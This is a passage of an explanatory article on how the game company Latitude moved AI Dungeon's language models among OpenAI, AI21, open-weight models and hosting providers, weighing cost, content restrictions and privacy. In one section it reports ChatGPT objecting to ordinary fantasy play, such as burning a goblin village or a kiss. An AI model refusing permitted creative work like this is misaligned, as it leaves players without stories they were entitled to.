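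Latitude has since returned to a position close to Walton's of February 2021. Players choose their own safety setting, which defaults to "Safe", according to AI Dungeon's current help pages. The game generates several replies to each action so it can show another if one fails the filter. AI Dungeon's moderation policy does not apply to unpublished stories.

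## Relying on one provider, and how Latitude stopped

Latitude depended on OpenAI both for what it charged (dependence on price) and for what it allowed (dependence on permission). A company can escape one of these and still have the other. When OpenAI cut its token prices in 2022 and 2023, its customers paid less, but OpenAI could still close their accounts. In AI Dungeon's first days in 2019, Walton had GPT-2's weights and needed nobody's approval to use them, but the download charges forced him to take the game down.

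For about a year after Dragon's launch, Latitude had both problems with OpenAI. On AI Dungeon's help page about the filter dispute, Latitude calls OpenAI its "exclusive provider" of language models at the time.

### Replacing Griffin and Dragon

Latitude first replaced Griffin, the free model. A roadmap it published, apparently in late 2021, lists a new Griffin, "a fine-tuned GPT-J model", among recent releases and a new Dragon among its plans. GPT-J came from EleutherAI, a research group that had published the model's weights, so Latitude could train it further and run it on any server it could rent. GPT-J had six billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. Latitude's *What is Griffin?* warns that players may have to retry or edit Griffin's replies more often.

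For Dragon, Latitude needed a model closer to GPT-3. AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* announced a model for developers with 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. Latitude called AI21 soon after the launch, tried a prototype, then gave players an alpha version, according to AI21 Labs' *How Latitude scaled production of their gaming worlds while reducing costs* (2022). Walton told CNBC that Latitude had switched from OpenAI to AI21 by the end of 2021.

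Latitude replaced GPT-3 with GPT-J, which EleutherAI could not take back, and a large model from AI21. Like OpenAI, AI21 kept its model on its own computers and sold access to it, so Latitude now needed AI21's permission instead of OpenAI's to run Dragon.

### A smaller model and several attempts

The 178-billion-parameter model, Jurassic-1 Jumbo, was still expensive to run. After several experiments, AI21's team concluded that the game did not need a model that large and moved Dragon to Jurassic-1 Grande, which had 17 billion parameters. The change probably came in the second half of 2022, since Walton still described a model that needed eight or 16 high-end graphics processors in July and AI21 published its case study in December.

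Running a model of this kind takes work roughly in proportion to its number of parameters, so a reply from Grande required about a tenth of the computation of a reply from Jumbo. It also arrived sooner. Latitude used some of the savings on a method called Hydra, which worked like this:

1. The model wrote several different replies to the same action. It could do so because the system picks each token partly by chance.
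2. The software selected the best reply.
3. The player saw only that reply.

Even if Grande processed the whole request three times, it would do less than a third of the work Jumbo does to answer once. The saving could be larger, because a system can read the context once and then write several continuations. For a request with 1,000 tokens of context and 50 tokens of output, two extra replies add 100 tokens, or about 10 percent of the original total.

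AI21 Labs wrote that Hydra's quality was similar to that of larger models, and that Grande did better than GPT-J or OpenAI's Curie. It gave no test results and did not explain how the software chose the best reply. The claim is plausible, since generating several replies and choosing one usually helps if the software chooses reasonably well. But this method can't help when none of the replies is good, and a small model that loses track of a plot may do so in every reply.

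### The fall in the bill

Walton told CNBC, in the article that Newsio reposted, that Latitude's AI bills had fallen from nearly $200,000 a month at the 2021 peak to less than $100,000. He attributed the drop to AI21's cheaper model and the free, open models.

The game had also lost players during the filter dispute, which would have lowered the bill too. The article doesn't compare the number of requests before and after. But Latitude had given free players unlimited actions in December 2022, about three months before the article, and that should have raised its costs. The bill was still below $100,000, which suggests that each action had become much cheaper.

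The savings Walton described for CoreWeave are a separate matter. CoreWeave's customer story, *AI Dungeon*, has no date, but it describes the game as running on GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it was written after July 2020 and probably before the switch to AI21. In it, Walton says that Latitude moved its servers "after a few months" of struggling with demand, and that players' wait for the model fell by half. The move seems to date from 2020, when Latitude was running GPT-2 on rented graphics processors.

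So the 76 percent reduction that CoreWeave advertises probably came before the 2021 peak and does not explain the later fall. It does show how Latitude could depend less on one provider's price when it had the model's weights. Latitude moved the same weights to a cheaper hosting provider, which it could not do with GPT-3.

### Cost or creative freedom?

Walton told CNBC that Latitude switched because of cost. AI21 Labs put creative restrictions first and cost second. It wrote that OpenAI had a "policy of non-violence" that restricted quests, swords and fights, and that a role-playing adventure without weapons was impossible.

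The case study also quotes Ryan Seamons, Latitude's vice president of product. He said Latitude wanted a partner who understood "the nuances of the creative use case", and complained that other tools came with "direct orders and no problem-solving". The claim that OpenAI banned violence is in AI21's own words, not in his quoted remarks, and AI21 was selling a competing product. The case study's history is also unreliable in places. AI21 wrote that Latitude started with a Dungeons & Dragons plugin, but Walton had built a separate game.

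Latitude's statements from 2021 don't fit a general ban. When it announced its filter that April, it promised to keep supporting violence and consensual adult content. It is unlikely to have promised that if OpenAI had already prohibited content involving swords. Latitude was still using GPT-3 at the time, and players had been fighting monsters on Dragon for nine months.

AI21 was probably describing OpenAI's content filter, which Latitude said blocked fantasy violence. But under the August 2021 compromise, players who triggered the filter could continue on Latitude's own models, so the restriction was narrower than AI21 suggested.

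The timing of Latitude's move does not show whether price or the dispute mattered more. Latitude had faced high prices since 2020 but left only after the 2021 dispute, which suggests that the dispute prompted the move. But it may have had no alternative before then. According to AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1 was the first model of GPT-3's size open to developers in general, and Latitude contacted the company almost immediately, as it would have done if it had only wanted to save money.

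The two reasons overlapped. Under the August compromise, Latitude had to maintain models and servers for requests that OpenAI's filter rejected, so OpenAI's restrictions added to Latitude's costs.

Privacy was another grievance. According to AI Dungeon's account of the Taskup leak, in which a contractor posted players' text online, Latitude afterwards required stricter data protection from its suppliers. The next sentence says that OpenAI is no longer its main provider, but the account does not say that the leak caused the switch.

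Each account also suited its audience. Walton was speaking to a reporter about the cost of AI, AI21 was trying to attract customers, and Latitude wrote its help pages for players who felt betrayed. The evidence shows that cost and restrictions both troubled Latitude and that AI21 offered relief from both, but it doesn't show which was decisive.

### What Walton has said about suppliers

Walton has said little in his published interviews about the risk of relying on one supplier. On The NFX Podcast in early 2026, his investor James Currier brought up rising inference costs and asked what happened next. Walton replied that he had expanded the company too fast, straight out of college, and that Latitude was "caught between" OpenAI and the players over privacy and safety. He did not discuss the move to AI21 or draw a lesson about having several suppliers.

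The warning in CNBC's article, "Do not solely depend on OpenAI, ChatGPT or any other large language models," came from Suman Kanuganti, the founder of the chatbot company personal.ai. He added that a business whose supplier cuts off access is "gone".

The closest statement from Latitude is an unsigned sentence on AI Dungeon's help page: "Our architecture is no longer dependent on a single AI provider." Walton's remark that switching from GPT-2 to GPT-3 took little more than editing a string in the code suggests why this was technically possible. Both models take in text and return text, so the program around them can stay much the same. Latitude and AI21 also had the harder work of building a prototype, comparing models and continuing to adjust Dragon after its release.

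### OpenAI's models return

Latitude returned to OpenAI's models in 2023, when it added GPT-3.5, under the name ChatGPT, through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Latitude's *About our Premium AI Models* gives Microsoft's reputation for privacy and security as the most important reason for using Azure, and assures players that Azure never sends their text to OpenAI. After the Taskup leak, it was sensible to want to keep players' stories from the company that had made the model, though the arrangement made Latitude dependent on Microsoft's handling of the data.

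ChatGPT quickly became important to AI Dungeon. In October 2023 Latitude made it the default for new subscribers, replacing AI21's Dragon, according to its *Product Updates*. The same notes describe fixes for a bug that let players combine ChatGPT with the game's "mature" setting. Players who wanted mature stories had to choose another model.

The model's own restrictions also interfered with ordinary adventures. In *Improvements to AI Dungeon Help It Master the Art of Storytelling*, a Game Industry News reviewer joked about having to respect a goblin village's right to govern itself instead of burning it down, and wrote that even a kiss might trigger an objection from ChatGPT. These restrictions came from the model's training, so buying access from Microsoft instead of OpenAI did not remove them.

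This time, though, the restriction affected one model, not the whole game. In December 2023 Latitude introduced Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, and MythoMax, a version of Meta's Llama 2 tuned for storytelling. Both had public weights. In a player survey, over 75 percent of respondents preferred Mixtral to the other premium models. Latitude's *AI Versions and Updates* records that Mixtral replaced ChatGPT in January 2024 as the model free players could sample. A month later Latitude added OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but only for members of its two most expensive plans at the time.

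In Latitude's tests, MythoMax overtook AI21's model as well as GPT-J. Latitude reported in *Making MythoMax the main free model in AI Dungeon* that players chose MythoMax's replies 50 percent more often than Griffin's, and that MythoMax was also beating Dragon. Dragon, which subscribers paid for, by then used a newer AI21 model, still with 17 billion parameters. MythoMax was free and had 13 billion.

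| Period | Main free model | Main models for subscribers | Who held the subscriber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Griffin (GPT-2 or a small GPT-3; accounts differ) | Dragon (GPT-3) | OpenAI |
| End of 2021 | Griffin (GPT-J) | Dragon (Jurassic-1 Jumbo) | AI21 |
| December 2022 | Griffin (GPT-J) | Dragon (Jurassic-1 Grande) | AI21 |
| October 2023 | Griffin (GPT-J) | ChatGPT, Dragon (Jurassic-2 Mid) | OpenAI and Microsoft; AI21 |
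| Early 2024 | MythoMax | Mixtral, ChatGPT, Dragon | Anyone, for Mixtral; otherwise as before |

### Many models, and new suppliers

By June 2026 players could choose from about 20 model options. Latitude's *AI Models and their Differences* lists models from Mistral, Meta, Google and the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and GLM, all with public weights. It lists no OpenAI models, but Latitude does not disclose which models are used in Dynamic Small and Dynamic Large, two options that switch between models at random to reduce repetition.

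Latitude has also gone back to fine-tuning public models itself, as Walton did with GPT-2. With an outside developer, Gryphe Padar, it has made Wayfarer for dangerous adventures, Muse for character-driven stories and Equinox partly to reduce refusals. Public models can still refuse requests, and Hermes 3, a version of Llama, sometimes won't write violent scenes. But Latitude can retrain or replace such a model, whereas with ChatGPT it could only offer players an alternative.

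The largest models still need expensive hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters at a time. Latitude runs large mixture-of-experts models at DeepInfra, a company that rents out inference. In DeepInfra's *Building Efficient AI Inference on NVIDIA Blackwell Platform* (2026), Walton says the service provides the performance Latitude needs "at a cost that actually works at scale".

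NVIDIA's *Leading Inference Providers Achieve Lowest Token Cost With Open Source Models*, which is supplier marketing, says DeepInfra cut the cost of one large mixture-of-experts model from 20 cents to 5 cents per million tokens. At 5 cents, a request with 32,000 tokens costs about 0.16 cents. A Dragon action with about 1,000 tokens cost at least 4.2 cents at OpenAI's list price in 2020. Latitude may pay more than DeepInfra's rate, and its best models may cost more to run, but even at several times that rate it would pay less per action for far more context.

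Latitude still depends on other companies for computing, but it has a better chance of replacing them. If DeepInfra raised its prices or objected to players' stories, Latitude could take the same DeepSeek weights to another host, though that host would need enough suitable hardware and would have its own terms. Some models also disappear from the game because a provider retires them. With public weights, Latitude could keep an old model running elsewhere if enough players used it to justify the expense.

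NovelAI, a rival that appeared during the 2021 dispute, began with this arrangement. It used GPT-Neo, an earlier public model from EleutherAI, which put it beyond OpenAI's oversight. A reporter for Utah Business watched its Discord server grow from nothing to more than 6,000 members within days, before the service had reached its alpha test. NovelAI did not need a provider's permission to use its model, but it still had to pay for computers and so depended on their price. Independence in 2021 also meant starting with a much weaker model than GPT-3. That disadvantage is much smaller now that Latitude can offer public models that its players prefer to ones it once had to license.

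Latitude's newest product, Voyage, uses a closed model again. Launched on 21 April 2026, it lets players describe a world and then play a role-playing game in it. According to Outlook Respawn's *Design Your Own World* (2026), Voyage combines Latitude's own models with two families from Google, Gemini Flash for generating images and Gemma for processing text, audio and video. Gemma's weights are public, but Google provides Gemini Flash only as a service.

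Google is also an investor in Latitude, through its AI Futures Fund, according to Latitude's *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform, Signaling the Future of Gaming*. Startups in the fund can get early access to models, credits for Google's cloud and a chance to seek investment, according to Google's *AI Futures Fund*. Latitude has not said whether it receives credits. If it does, they lower some of its present costs, and Google could end them. As an investor, Google has a reason to keep Latitude in business, but its interests as a supplier may differ from its interests as a shareholder.

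Voyage's design limits what Latitude would lose in a dispute with a provider. Its World Engine, which is Latitude's own software, tracks characters' health, belongings, locations and relationships outside the language model. If Google withdrew Gemini Flash, Latitude would need another source of images, but it could keep running Gemma and would still have its own records of players' worlds.
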